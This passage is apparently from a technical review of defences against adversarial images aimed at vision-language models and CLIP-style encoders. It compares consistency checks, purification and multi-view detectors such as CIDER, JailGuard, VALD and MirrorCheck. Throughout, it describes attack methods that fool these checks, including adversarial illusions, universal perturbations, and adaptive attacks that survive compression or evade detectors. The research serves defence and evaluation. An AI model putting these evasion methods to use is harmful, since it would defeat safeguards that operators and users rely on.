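These figures probably overstate how well VLAD would perform in use, because the test included only clean videos that the classifier labelled correctly. In practice, the classifier would mislabel some clean videos, and CLIP's predictions would differ from many of those labels too. The attackers also had full access to the classifier but did not try to fool CLIP. Mumcu and Yilmaz accept that an attack on both could succeed.

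### Near-chance results on VLM answers

The same idea has done badly when the model under attack is a VLM. *MirrorCheck* (Fares, Ziu and colleagues, 2024) included a direct check as a baseline for its own detector, using CLIP to compare each input image with the VLM's answer. The test used 1,000 clean and 1,000 attacked images, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| VLM | Accuracy of the direct check |
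|---|---|
| UniDiffuser | 57–59% |
| BLIP | 55–61% |
| BLIP-2 | 58–62% |
| Img2Prompt | 55–56% |
| LLaVA | 52% |
| OpenFlamingo | 51% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 51% |

The ranges cover different attacks on the same model. An accuracy of 60% could mean catching 60% of attacks while flagging 40% of clean images. At those rates, the service with a million images and 100 attacks a day would catch 60 attacks and raise about 400,000 false alarms.

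The result is surprising because many of these attacks used a randomly selected COCO caption as their target. If such an attack works, the VLM's answer should have nothing to do with the original picture, and the check handles that case best. Fares and colleagues' experiments don't isolate the cause, so the explanations that follow are inferences.

The check may miss attacks because the same perturbation misleads both the VLM and the check's encoder. LLaVA uses a copy of CLIP's image encoder, so a perturbation that makes LLaVA describe the wrong scene has probably changed CLIP's embedding in the same direction. The false answer would then match the attacked image's embedding reasonably well. Some of the other attacks made the image's features resemble those of a target picture, which could have a similar effect. This can't be the whole explanation, because MirrorCheck's own method, which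 compares images with images, also uses CLIP encoders and did far better on most of the same attacks. Scoring the false answers against the original images would help test this. If they scored low there but high against the attacked images, that would show the attack had changed CLIP's embedding too.

A poor threshold could also produce these numbers. For the paintings, a threshold of 0.3 passes two of the ten true pairs and flags every false one, for an accuracy of 60% on balanced data. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 raises the accuracy to 100%.

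Whether the VLM is answering questions or writing captions probably matters too. The three lowest results all come from question answering, while most of the higher ones come from captioning. A short answer gives CLIP less to compare with the picture. With MiniGPT-4, the attacks may have changed the answers less, since MirrorCheck's own method also scored only 66% to 67% there.

Another reason Fares and colleagues give for avoiding image-text comparison is that models like CLIP treat a sentence rather like a bag of words. CLIP may give "a dog chasing a man" and "a man chasing a dog" nearly the same score. This would hide subtle errors, but it doesn't explain why the check missed captions about entirely different scenes.

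VLAD also had an advantage over the direct check. It compares each video with every action on a fixed list, so anything that raises or lowers all of a video's scores together cancels out. The direct check produces only one score, with no others to compare it to, so a cluttered but genuine photo might score 0.22 with an accurate answer while an attacked photo scores 0.23 with a false one.

If shared mistakes are part of the problem, a different encoder might help, but another encoder isn't necessarily independent of CLIP. OpenCLIP is a public reproduction of CLIP, and *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) points out that one of OpenCLIP's main training sets contains two billion image-text pairs filtered with OpenAI's CLIP. ALIGN's data did not go through that filter, so ALIGN is a better candidate for a second check, though it may have similar weaknesses because it was trained on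 the same task.

### Whole images and regions

The direct check reduces the whole picture to a single vector, which limits its use against patches. A patch designed for a different model might barely affect CLIP's embedding of the scene. The check could then catch a false answer, but the score wouldn't show where the patch was. The check would miss a patch that also dominates CLIP's embedding. For example, if both models represent a banana on a table as a toaster, the image would match the answer "a toaster".

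Comparing the text with separate regions of the image might help. Suppose the defender divides the image into a three-by-three grid and embeds each tile. A patch covering 2% of the image would fill about 18% of a tile that contained it, so it would have more influence on that tile's embedding and none on the other eight. The answer "a toaster" would match one tile well and the rest badly, which would be suspicious. The defender would embed the text only once, but would compute nine image embeddings instead of one.

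Correct answers about clean images produce the same pattern. In a photo of a small dog on a beach, "a dog" matches the tile with the dog and none of the tiles with sand or sky. Flagging an image because some tiles match badly would cause constant false alarms. Accepting it because one tile matches well would let attacks through, since the tile with the patch can supply that match. Larger, overlapping crops would reduce the false alarms, but the patch would again fill less of each crop. CLIP's training offers limited help because, although Radford and colleagues trained it on random crops, each crop kept the caption of the full picture.

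The closest evidence comes from DPS, another baseline defence in Fares and colleagues' tests, which crops the image and checks whether the VLM's answers change. Its accuracy was 81% to 95%, compared with 51% to 62% for the direct check. This suggests that partial views contain useful evidence, but DPS compares answers with each other instead of scoring regions against text, and the tests used perturbations, not patches.

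## Can an attacker forge image-text agreement?

The perturbations in Fares and colleagues' tests may have misled the check's encoder by accident. An attacker can also mislead it on purpose, often with changes too small for a person to notice, so that a false text scores higher than a true caption.

The approach that defeated the early image detectors also works here, because an attacker with the encoder's weights can calculate how each colour value affects the score. If I is the image encoder, T the text encoder and t the false text, the attacker solves

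maximize cos( I(x + δ), T(t) ), with max |δᵢ| ≤ ε

The changes can be tiny because their effects accumulate. A 224-by-224 image has 150,528 colour values. If the effects of changing them simply added up, each change would need to contribute only about 0.000003 to raise a score from 0.09 to 0.57.

An attacker must fool both the VLM and the consistency check, but the two may share an encoder. According to *X-Transfer Attacks* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025), LLaVA-1.5 and OpenFlamingo use the same CLIP encoder from OpenAI, and BLIP-2 and the second version of MiniGPT-4 both use one from EVA-CLIP, a later CLIP variant. If the check uses the VLM's own encoder, evading it probably takes the attacker little extra effort.

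### Adversarial illusions

Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, measured how far an attacker can raise the score. They attacked two public encoders, ImageBind, which extends one version of CLIP to sound, thermal images and other inputs, and AudioCLIP, which extends another version to sound. For each of 100 ImageNet photos, they chose a wrong label at random, wrote it as a caption such as "A photo of a dog", and searched for a perturbation that brought the photo's embedding close to the caption's.

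| Pair | ImageBind score | False label ranked first | AudioCLIP score | False label ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True caption, no attack | 0.29 | – | 0.14 | – |
| False caption, no attack | 0.09 | 0% | 0.07 | 1% |
| False caption, ε = 1/255 | 0.57 | 93% | 0.36 | 90% |
| False caption, ε = 4/255 | 0.87 | 100% | 0.65 | 100% |
| False caption, ε = 8/255 | 0.92 | 100% | 0.73 | 100% |
| False caption, ε = 16/255 | 0.96 | 100% | 0.78 | 100% |

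Even when the attacker could change each colour value by only one step out of 255, the false caption scored about twice as high as a true one. If a check flags pairs that score below a threshold, raising that threshold would therefore flag genuine pairs long before it flagged most of these attacks.

At 16/255, the score of 0.96 means that the photo's embedding is about 16 degrees from the caption's, compared with 73 degrees for a typical true pair. Ordinary photos never come that close to their captions because of the modality gap, so the attack has moved the photo's embedding out of the region for images and into the region for texts.

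Zhang and colleagues didn't need to know what other software would do with the embedding. They passed the attacked photos' ImageBind embeddings to an image generator, and a separate classifier gave 64% of the resulting pictures the attacker's label. With clean photos, only 42% of the generated pictures got the correct label.

### One image that matches many texts

An illusion matches one text, so the attacker has to know roughly what the VLM will say. Freiberger and colleagues removed that requirement by making single images that match many texts. Their search maximizes the image's lowest score across a list of captions, so that no caption is left with a low score.

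The researchers tried this on ten famous paintings, which score 0.27 to 0.33 with their own titles. One image scored 0.54 or 0.55 with all ten titles. It looks like abstract noise, but a second image, which stayed within 15 steps of an existing picture, still scored 0.45 to 0.49. A third, made without using CLIP's weights, scored 0.32 to 0.38. To make it, the researchers generated about 31 candidate images at a time, kept improving on the best-scoring ones, and repeated this 18,000 times.

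The modality gap helps explain how one image can match ten unrelated titles. All texts lie in the same region of the space, so a point in the middle of that region is fairly close to every one of them. Suppose that any two of n texts have a similarity of c. A vector pointing towards their average then has the same similarity with each:

√( (1 + (n − 1) · c) / n )

With ten texts and c = 0.51, the average for two COCO captions, the formula gives 0.75. Adding more texts never lowers it below 0.71. Real photos can't reach these values because they lie in a different region, but an optimized image can leave that region.

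Such an image also matches texts the attacker never considered. Freiberger and colleagues made one for 25 ImageNet labels. It scored higher with those labels than 99.9% of the real photos in the 25 categories, and it beat an average of 87% of the photos in the other 975 categories. *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (2024) describes an even more general image, built using 100 random captions, that was the best match for more than 21,000 of 25,000 test captions. The most successful ordinary image was the best match for 102. These experiments concerned image search, but an image like this could also pass a consistency check whatever the VLM said about it.

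To test the role of the gap, Freiberger and colleagues moved the image and text embeddings towards each other until the gap was half its original size. The image that had outscored 99.9% of real photos now outscored only 3.2%. New images made against the shifted encoder outscored 39% to 63% of real photos, depending on the method, so narrowing the gap weakens the attack but doesn't stop it.

A trained detector did better, distinguishing these images from clean ones with 99% accuracy, but the researchers had made all the test images with the same method and encoder as the training images. Carlini and Wagner's results suggest that such a detector may mostly learn to recognize the traces of one attack.

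### Flagging suspiciously high scores

True pairs score around 0.3, so an operator could flag scores that are too high as well as too low. An upper limit of 0.5 would flag nearly every illusion in the table at 4/255 or above and none of the paintings.

An attacker can get around an upper limit on the similarity score by stopping earlier. Zhang and colleagues tested an attack that uses only the encoder's outputs, not its weights. It makes random changes to the image and keeps those that help. The researchers ended each run as soon as the encoder ranked the false label first. On ImageBind, this worked for 98% of images after about 19,000 queries on average. The attacked images scored 0.26 with their false captions, slightly below the 0.29 average for true pairs, so an upper limit would hardly ever flag them.

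The same thing happened with Titan, a commercial Amazon encoder with secret weights. True pairs scored 0.47 on average and attacked images 0.42. The attack fooled Titan on 42% of 50 images when it started from perturbations made on public encoders, and on 30% when it started from scratch. The attack cost a little over a dollar per image. A consistency check would usually give an attacker less information than Titan did, because it only accepts or rejects an image instead of returning an embedding.

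An upper limit on the score may be more useful when the attacker needs the model to generate something. The ImageBind attacks that stopped at 0.26 were good enough for classification, but none of the pictures generated from them got the attacker's label. When Zhang and colleagues ran the search for 100,000 queries, the average score rose to 0.37 and 38% of the pictures got the label. Scores for true pairs had a standard deviation of 0.06. If they follow a bell curve, a limit of 0.37 would catch about half of these longer attacks and wrongly flag about one genuine pair in ten. That is far too many false alarms for a large service, but the limit would narrow the range of scores an attacker could use.

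Maximising the score isn't the best strategy for attacking image captioning either. Sawai and Zhou (2026), in *GapAttack*, recorded attacks at different similarity levels and found that captioning success did not rise steadily with the score. They then added a second goal to the search, to keep the embedding where clean images normally lie along the line between the image and text centres, while still letting the score rise through all the other directions. At a similarity of 0.5, the false label was among the ten closest matches to the caption for 57% of images on one captioning model. Without the second goal, the best result was 44%.

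This attack would still fail against an upper limit of 0.45. But it weakens the related idea of detecting attacks by looking for image embeddings that have moved towards the texts. Clean images occupy a narrow band along that direction, and Sawai and Zhou tuned the attack so that the attacked images had the same average position as clean ones. They did not test it against a detector, and matching the average doesn't guarantee that each image stays inside the band. They also allowed changes of up to 32/255, much more than most studies allow.

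The score and the VLM's answer are also partly separate targets, because CLIP's score comes from one summary vector while LLaVA's language model receives a grid of vectors. An attacker could probably use the grid to produce the false answer while keeping the score at an ordinary 0.3. An upper limit on the score would only add one more condition to the attacker's combined objective.

### Using a different encoder

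If the VLM and the check use the same encoder, the obvious remedy is to give the check a different one. Zhang and colleagues measured how well this might work by making illusions on one encoder and testing them on others, at ε = 16/255. They used two versions of OpenCLIP, one a vision transformer (ViT) and the other a ResNet, an older convolutional design. ImageBind is based on a ViT version of CLIP, and AudioCLIP on a ResNet version. The table shows how often the tested encoder ranked the attacker's label first.

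| Illusion made on | ImageBind | OpenCLIP (ViT) | AudioCLIP | OpenCLIP (ResNet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | – | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenCLIP (ViT) | 100% | – | 1% | 0% |
| AudioCLIP | 0% | 0% | – | 92% |
| OpenCLIP (ResNet) | 0% | 0% | 88% | – |
| Both versions of OpenCLIP | 100% | 100% | 90% | 100% |

An illusion made on one encoder almost always worked on encoders of the same design and almost never on others. A check that used a different design would have stopped these attacks. But optimizing against both designs at once barely lowered the attacker's success rate on either.

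The 100% figures for OpenCLIP in the last row come from the encoders that the researchers attacked directly, so only the ImageBind and AudioCLIP results show transfer. The AudioCLIP model was a partly trained version that remained close to CLIP. Illusions did not transfer to the fully trained AudioCLIP, so enough further training can make a model derived from CLIP behave like a different encoder.

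Attackers can use more than two encoders, because dozens are public. Huang and colleagues used up to 64 to build a single perturbation that works on any photo. At each step, their program chose a few encoders from the set, favouring those that the current perturbation fooled least. The perturbation budget was 12/255. They then added the perturbation to images from eight datasets and tested it on nine encoders outside the set.

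| Encoders used to build the perturbation | Average loss of accuracy on nine unseen encoders |
|---|---|
| 1 | 48% |
| 16 | 69% |
| 32 | 74% |
| 64 | 76% |

A second version pushed every photo towards a text chosen by the attacker. With 64 encoders, that text became the best match for 80% of images on average. The rate was 100% on CIFAR-10, where the text competed with ten labels, and 57% on ImageNet, where it competed with 1,000. A patch built the same way cut accuracy by 96%, even on encoders trained to resist perturbations, although the researchers set no fixed size limit and only discouraged large patches.

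These results matter for the consistency check because the same perturbations also changed what VLMs wrote. Huang and colleagues designed one perturbation to match "A great white shark flying over a bridge". When they added it to a photo of a city, LLaVA's caption was "A shark is flying over a city". A check using one of the nine unseen encoders would compare that caption with an image the attacker had already moved towards a very similar text. The researchers didn't run such a check, and the effect on VLMs was usually weaker than in this example. Most captions shared only a modest amount of wording with the target text.

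The nine encoders are also less varied than they might seem. Five came from OpenAI, and several of the others were closely related to encoders in the set of 64. ALIGN was not among the nine, so its resistance to this attack is unknown. The operator could choose an encoder at random for each image, as MirrorCheck does, but that helps less if one perturbation fools most of the candidates.

Universal perturbations also work on commercial VLMs to some extent. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026) reports an attack that uses one perturbation designed to steer many different photos to the same false content. On photos not used to build the perturbation, the attack outperformed the strongest earlier attack of this kind by 23.7% on GPT-4o and 19.9% on Gemini 2.0.

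### Why jailbreak images transfer less well

Other experiments seem to contradict these results. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, attacked and tested more than 40 open VLMs. Each image made the VLMs it was optimized against give harmful answers, usually within 500 search steps. The images had almost no effect on other VLMs, even those with the same image encoder. Optimizing an image against eight VLMs at once did not help it transfer to others.

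Schaeffer and colleagues got attack images to transfer only between very similar models. In one test, four VLMs started from identical parts and differed only in some of their later training data. The models were scored on how harmful and useful their answers were. An image optimized against the first model raised its score from about 15% to about 87.5%, and raised the other three models' scores to between 40% and 60%. Optimizing an image against eight models very similar to the target sometimes raised the target's score to near the maximum.

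Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, offer an explanation. Suppose that a network turns an input x into an internal vector φ(x) and then calculates its output as w · φ(x). A second network rotates every internal vector, and its final step reverses the rotation, so it gives exactly the same outputs. Any change to the input affects both networks equally. But if an attacker adds a vector δ directly to the internal state, the outputs change by

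w · δ in the first network, and w · (Qδ) in the second

where Q is the rotation that relates the two networks. For a random rotation in H dimensions, the best attack on the first network has on average only about √(2/(πH)) of its original effect on the second, and half the time it pushes the output the wrong way. With 4,096 dimensions, that is about 1%.

Gupta and colleagues argue that an image acts on a VLM's language model more like a change to its internal state than like ordinary input. Each VLM learns its own projection, and after projection, no two of the VLMs they compared represented the same images similarly. When they optimized the projected vectors directly, bypassing the encoder and projection, the attacks did transfer.

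This explanation fits jailbreaks better than false descriptions. A jailbreak image may rely on quirks in how one language model responds to one projection. A forged embedding makes the image encoder represent a shark, and every working VLM has to learn a projection that turns that representation into the word "shark". That would explain why Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's false descriptions transferred to commercial models while these jailbreaks did not transfer between open ones.

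An operator who relies on a consistency check can therefore take little reassurance from these failures to transfer. The attacks that transfer poorly try to elicit harmful answers, and they can succeed without disturbing the match between image and text. Forging that match requires changing what the encoder represents, and such changes transfer much better.

### Compressing the image first

An operator can also keep the encoder and try to damage the perturbation before it gets there. JPEG compression discards fine detail, which perturbations often depend on. When Zhang and colleagues compressed their illusions and classified them again, the attack success rate fell from 100% to 5% on ImageBind and to 27% on AudioCLIP. The average ImageBind score with the false caption dropped from 0.77 to 0.17, low enough for a consistency check to catch many of the attacks.

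They then tested an attacker who knew about the defence. JPEG rounds numbers, which prevents the attacker from calculating how a small change to a pixel affects the result. The researchers replaced the rounding with a smooth approximation during the search. After real compression, the new illusions' success rate returned to 88% for ImageBind and rose to 94% for AudioCLIP. The ImageBind score after compression was 0.40, again higher than for a true pair.

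Compression can also be part of a detector that needs no text. The detector embeds an image and several altered copies, then checks whether the embeddings stay close together. Zhang and colleagues used six alterations, including compression, blur, colour changes and mirroring. On ImageBind, clean photos had an average similarity of 0.88 with their altered copies, compared with 0.37 for ordinary illusions. Illusions designed to survive compression reached 0.78, and the researchers concluded that these evade the detector too.

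That conclusion seems too strong for some of the alterations. On AudioCLIP, a clean photo and its mirror image had an average similarity of 0.97 (standard deviation 0.02), compared with 0.71 (standard deviation 0.07) for the compression-resistant illusions. A threshold of 0.9 would separate the two groups almost completely. But the attacker in this test had prepared only for compression. An attacker who expected the mirror test could average over mirrored copies during the search, as Brown and colleagues did with rotations.

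### Rebuilding the image with a generative model

Generative purification goes further than compression by rebuilding the whole image. *Breaking the Illusion* (Akbarian, Baninajjar and colleagues, 2025) uses a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs it with some randomness. A VAE trained on ordinary images tends to reproduce the features those images share and lose the unusual detail of a perturbation. The defence makes ten reconstructions, runs the rest of the system on each, and returns the most common result.

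The researchers tested the defence on ready-made ImageBind illusions, using the same image generator as Zhang and colleagues. Without the defence, 62% of the generated pictures got the attacker's label and none got the correct one. With it, none got the attacker's label and 43% got the correct one, about the same as for clean photos with no defence. The defence also reduced the attacked images' similarity to their false captions from 0.72 to 0.12, close to the 0.09 for an unattacked photo. A consistency check that compared a false answer with a purified image would probably give a low score again.

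Much simpler defences also stopped these attacks. In the same tests, JPEG compression cut the share of pictures given the attacker's label to zero, but only 25% of the pictures then got the correct label. The VAE was better at recovering the original content. A better test of security is whether a defence withstands an attacker who prepares for it, and JPEG compression did not.

Akbarian and colleagues describe their threat model as black-box, meaning here that the attacker can't optimize through the VAE. They also tried one attack that did optimize through it, for up to 3,000 steps, but most of the attacked images still had a similarity below 0.19 with the false caption. Without the VAE, the search usually passed 0.8 within 1,000 steps. Their threshold for success, 0.8, is strict, but 0.19 is also below the 0.26 that was enough to fool ImageBind's classification.

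This result is more encouraging than the JPEG one, but it covers only one attack. The researchers attribute the attack's failure partly to the VAE disrupting the gradients, which the attacker uses to work out how to change each pixel. Carlini and Wagner overcame a similar obstacle by redesigning their attack, and a longer search or a better approximation of the gradients might work here. Akbarian and colleagues used an unmodified, publicly available VAE, so an attacker could download the same one and keep testing attacks against it.

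## Do checks that compare several views of an input work better?

Detectors that compare several views of an input catch far more ordinary attacks than a single image-text score does. The direct CLIP check was right 51% to 62% of the time on VLM answers, while most of the newer detectors score between 80% and 99% in similar tests. But few developers have seriously tested their detectors against attackers who know about them, and the available results from such tests are noticeably worse.

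A single similarity score depends on how cluttered the photo is and how the text is worded, as well as on any attack. Clutter and wording affect a second score for the same input in much the same way, so the difference between the two scores should depend more on the attack.

### Similarity before and after denoising

*Cross-modality Information Check for Detecting Jailbreaking in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea in a detector called CIDER. CIDER takes an image and the user's request as input and is designed to detect jailbreaks that rely on a perturbed image. The researchers assume that the perturbation carries some of the meaning of harmful requests, which moves the image's embedding closer to the embeddings of those requests.

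They tested this with 40 harmful requests, five adversarial images and five clean ImageNet photos, using LLaVA-1.5's encoders. For a given request, the adversarial images almost always scored higher than the clean photos. But no single threshold separated the two groups well, because scores varied widely between requests.

Suppose one request scores 0.10 with a clean photo and 0.14 with an adversarial image, while another scores 0.16 and 0.20. The attack adds 0.04 both times, but a threshold of 0.15 misses the first attack and flags the second clean photo.

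CIDER avoids this problem by comparing each image with a cleaned-up version of itself:

1. It embeds the request t and the image x.
2. It runs a diffusion denoiser, a generative model that removes noise, for 350 iterations and embeds the result every 50.
3. It flags the input if any denoised version x_d has lost too much similarity to the request:

cos( T(t), I(x) ) − cos( T(t), I(x_d) ) > τ

In the example, if denoising removes most of the attack's 0.04 and barely changes the clean scores, a threshold τ of 0.02 catches both attacks without a false alarm.

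Xu and colleagues set τ so that 95% of clean images would pass. CIDER then detected 79.7% of 800 attacks, which paired each of 160 harmful requests with five images from one earlier attack method. The test therefore probably included very few distinct images. On 800 pairs made with a second method, CIDER detected 93.9%. It cut the share of attacks that produced a harmful answer from 60% to 0% on LLaVA and from 57% to 9% on MiniGPT-4.

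CIDER's false alarm rate in ordinary use seems to be far above its 5% target. On MM-Vet, a general test of image understanding, it lowered the VLMs' performance by about 30%. Xu and colleagues suspect this is because CIDER refuses outright whenever it flags an image.

The choice of calibration data may explain why it flags so many. The researchers set τ using clean photos paired with harmful requests that were mostly unrelated to the photos, so denoising had little similarity to remove. Real users ask about what is in the picture, and denoising a photo of a dog could easily lower its similarity to a question about the dog.

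The researchers also tried passing the denoised image to the VLM instead of refusing. This restored performance on MM-Vet but lost much of the protection, because many attacks still worked after denoising.

Xu and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew about CIDER. Such an attacker could look for a perturbation that survives the denoiser, or could add a term to the search that keeps the image's similarity to the request low, so that denoising has no added similarity to remove. The second option looks promising because a jailbreak works by changing the language model's predictions, which doesn't require the image to resemble the request. CIDER is also meant only for optimized perturbations, not for harmful text written in an image.

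### Answers to altered copies

Another approach changes the input slightly and checks whether the model's answer changes. *JailGuard* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) includes 18 ways to alter a prompt or an image. It sends several altered copies to the model and flags the input if the answers differ too much. Some alterations break a jailbreak and others don't, so the model may refuse some copies and comply with others.

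JailGuard turns each answer into a vector and calculates the cosine similarity Sᵢⱼ between every two answers. Dividing each row of similarities by its total gives a list Qᵢ, which describes how answer i relates to all the others. The difference between two answers is then

Dᵢⱼ = Σₖ Qᵢ(k) · log( Qᵢ(k) / Qⱼ(k) )

and JailGuard raises an alarm if any Dᵢⱼ is above a threshold. Suppose the model refuses two copies and complies with a third. The refusals have a similarity of 0.9 with each other and 0.1 with the third answer. D is then about 0.005 between the two refusals and 1.5 between the first refusal and the harmful answer.

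JailGuard only works if the model sometimes refuses. Xu and colleagues ran it on the same attacks as CIDER, and it detected 32% of them on InstructBLIP, 40% on LLaVA-1.5, 70% on MiniGPT-4, 78% on Qwen-VL and 94% on GPT-4V. CIDER detected 79.7% whichever model it protected, because it doesn't query the model. They didn't report how often JailGuard flagged clean images, so the comparison is incomplete.

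JailGuard is also slow. On LLaVA-1.5, an answer took 6.4 seconds without a defence, 7.4 seconds with CIDER and 53 seconds with JailGuard.

Kadvil, Fares and Tal (2026), in *VALD*, cut this cost by running a cheaper check first. Their system is meant for attacks that cause false descriptions, and it works in three stages:

1. It makes ten altered copies of the image by cropping, masking pixels, blurring and compressing. The VLM's own image encoder embeds them all. If they are similar enough to the original on average, the VLM answers as usual.
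2. Otherwise, the VLM describes the original and all ten copies, and VALD compares the descriptions using JailGuard's formula.
3. If the descriptions differ too much, a larger language model combines them into one, keeping the details that recur.

In tests of three attacks on three VLMs, VALD detected between 91% and 99.9% of the attacked images and flagged 4% to 7% of the clean ones. Most clean images went through only the first stage, which increased the time per answer from 1.8 to 1.9 seconds. The full process took 22.9 seconds, compared with 52.7 for SmoothVLM, the random-masking defence from Sun and colleagues.

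When one image in 20 was an attack, only 57% of VALD's alarms were real. In a service with 100 attacks among a million images, a 4% false-positive rate would mean about 40,000 false alarms. But VALD repairs its answers for flagged images instead of rejecting the images, so a false alarm takes about 21 seconds of computing and the user still gets a description. On clean images, the final captions matched human-written ones as well as the unprotected model's did, with similarity scores of 0.723 and 0.722. A false-positive rate that is too high for a detector that refuses images can therefore be acceptable for one that repairs answers.

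These tests covered only captioning. Combining descriptions may work less well when the user needs one exact detail. In one failure, the VLM reported three motorcycles for most of the altered copies, although the photo showed two, and the final caption repeated the error.

Kadvil and colleagues did not design an attack against VALD, but one of their three attacks, M-Attack, uses random crops during its search. When the researchers limited VALD's alterations to crops, the captions of M-Attack images scored 0.359, almost the same as with no defence (0.360). The captions scored 0.707 with blur alone and 0.673 with the full mix of alterations.

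An attack that anticipated one kind of alteration therefore completely defeated the check that used it, but checks that used the other three kinds still worked. The next test should be an attack that averages over all four kinds during the search.

### A new picture made from the answer

MirrorCheck, by Fares and colleagues, turns the VLM's answer back into a picture and compares it with the original:

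1. The VLM describes the image x.
2. An image generator such as Stable Diffusion makes a new image x_gen from the description.
3. One or more image encoders embed both images. The score is their average similarity, S = (1/n) · Σₖ cos( Iₖ(x), Iₖ(x_gen) ).
4. MirrorCheck flags the input if S is below a threshold.

If an attack makes the VLM describe a beach as a city street, the generator produces a street, which should look very different from the beach. Both embeddings come from images, so the modality gap doesn't affect the score. In one test, clean images had an average similarity of 0.72 to their regenerated versions, compared with 0.41 for attacked images.

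The researchers compared MirrorCheck with adapted versions of other detectors in the same tests as the direct CLIP check. The ranges again cover different attacks on the same model.

| VLM | MirrorCheck | CIDER | JailGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniDiffuser | 95–98% | 80–84% | 81–83% |
| BLIP | 93–97% | 81–85% | 79–84% |
| BLIP-2 | 94–99% | 77–87% | 80–89% |
| Img2Prompt | 90–92% | 79–83% | 81–83% |
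| LLaVA | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| OpenFlamingo | 81% | 84% | 87% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 67% | 85% | 85% |

Like the direct check, MirrorCheck did best when the VLM wrote captions and worst when LLaVA, OpenFlamingo and MiniGPT-4 answered questions. CIDER still detected the attacks on MiniGPT-4 with 85% accuracy, which suggests that the perturbation was easier to find than its effect on the answer.

Comparing answers from more models doesn't by itself make detection reliable. Fares and colleagues also gave each image to five VLMs and flagged it when their answers differed. This check was right only 57% to 70% of the time, possibly because VLMs often describe the same clean image differently.

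MirrorCheck also has a high false-positive rate, which is easy to miss when looking only at its accuracy. The researchers chose the threshold that maximized the gap between the true-positive and false-positive rates. On UniDiffuser, where the basic version had one of its better results, this gave a true-positive rate of 91.7% and a false-positive rate of 8.5%. At that rate, a service with a million images a day would get about 85,000 false alarms.

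The choice of encoder made a large difference in the same test. Accuracy was 87% to 92% with four CLIP encoders but 37%, worse than guessing, with a fifth. With the fifth encoder, attacked images were more similar to their regenerated versions (0.81) than clean images were to theirs (0.75). The attack had probably been optimized on that encoder, so the encoder produced similar embeddings for the attacked beach and the generated street. Comparing images with images doesn't help if the attack works on the encoder used to compare them.

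The full version of MirrorCheck therefore picks its generator and encoders at random for each image and adds a little noise to the encoders' weights. Checking an image takes about 15 seconds, 5 for generation and 10 for comparison. Using fewer generation steps cuts the total to 1.2 seconds, but the researchers report slightly worse detection.

Fares and colleagues then attacked MirrorCheck with full knowledge of the system:

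minimize L(F(x + δ), y_target) + λ · E[ 1 − S(x + δ) ], with max |δᵢ| ≤ 8/255

E averages over the generator's randomness and the encoder noise, and S here averages over every encoder the defence might pick. The VLM's answer consists of separate words, so the attacker can't directly calculate how a small change to a pixel affects the generated picture. The researchers got around this with a small network trained to link the VLM's internal state to the generator's input. The search ran for 100 steps per image. MirrorCheck's accuracy was about 95% with three encoders at the two lower noise levels, and over 98% with seven or more.

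The test used only ten image-target pairs, so a detector that catches all ten attacks could plausibly have a true detection rate as low as 74%, the lower limit at 95% confidence. The attack may also have been too weak, because it ran for few steps and relied on an approximation.

A second adaptive attack, with a different objective, was better at evading detection. When the attacker knew all the encoders, MirrorCheck detected 55% to 75% of attacks without the added noise and 50% to 85% with it. When the attacker didn't know two of the encoders, it detected 80% to 90%. Evading the detector made the attack less effective, lowering the average similarity between the VLM's caption and the attacker's target from 0.73 to between 0.60 and 0.67. Keeping some encoders secret seems to help, but the earlier results on transfer suggest that an attacker could offset some of that benefit by optimizing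 against dozens of public encoders.

### Many prompts instead of one

The direct CLIP check gives each image only one score. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) instead compares each image with 70 general prompts. The detector protects CLIP-style encoders used as classifiers, which label a photo by finding the class name that matches it best. The prompts fall into seven groups: animals, vehicles, people, food, objects, scenes and plants. They don't depend on the classifier's labels.

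For prompt tᵢ, the score is sᵢ = cos( I(x), T(tᵢ) ). The detector summarizes the 70 scores, together with a few other measurements, in 43 numbers:

- Four numbers for each group give its total positive score, average, spread and highest score, which makes 28.
- Nine describe the overall pattern, such as whether one group dominates and whether prompts with similar meanings get similar scores.
- Two measure how far the scores in the two strongest groups lie from those of clean photos.
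- Three more come from slightly shifted, blurred or recoloured copies and from the length of the image's embedding. Two of these measure how much the embedding and the scores change between copies.
- One measures how evenly the scores are spread over the groups after the detector smooths them across related prompts.

A small network learns from clean and attacked photos to tell the two apart. For example, an attack that makes CLIP label a ship as a frog might raise the score for frogs but leave the scores for vehicles unusually high for a photo of a frog. That combination could be suspicious even if each score looks normal on its own.

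The researchers first tested attacks aimed only at the classifier. With the ViT-B/16 encoder, the detector's AUROC against PGD, a standard iterative attack, was 98.9% on CIFAR-10 and, on two other sets of labelled photos, 98.0% (STL-10) and 98.2% (Tiny-ImageNet). When trained only on PGD attacks, the detector had an AUROC between 90% and 99.8% on four other kinds of attack across three encoders.

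Comparing altered copies helped more than any other addition. On CIFAR-10, the group scores and the two measures of overall balance detected 74% of attacks at a 5% false-positive rate. Adding the two measurements of change between copies raised this to 88%, and the full set detected 93%.

Some of these attacks were easy to detect, though. On Tiny-ImageNet with the same encoder, a baseline that used only the classifier's confidence in its top label had an AUROC of 99.4% against PGD, slightly better than using all 43 numbers. On STL-10, the same baseline had an AUROC of only 67%.

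A separate comparison used attacks that were also optimized to evade the detector. The table gives AUROC, and the averages cover PGD and two other attacks.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, average | STL-10, PGD | STL-10, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response profiles | 82.4% | 79.3% | 86.0% | 83.8% |
| Nearest neighbours | 73.5% | 69.2% | 77.6% | 73.8% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 74.1% | 69.3% | 76.8% | 73.2% |
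| Kernel density | 72.8% | 68.9% | 78.4% | 75.2% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | 68.4% | 65.6% | 67.0% | 64.8% |

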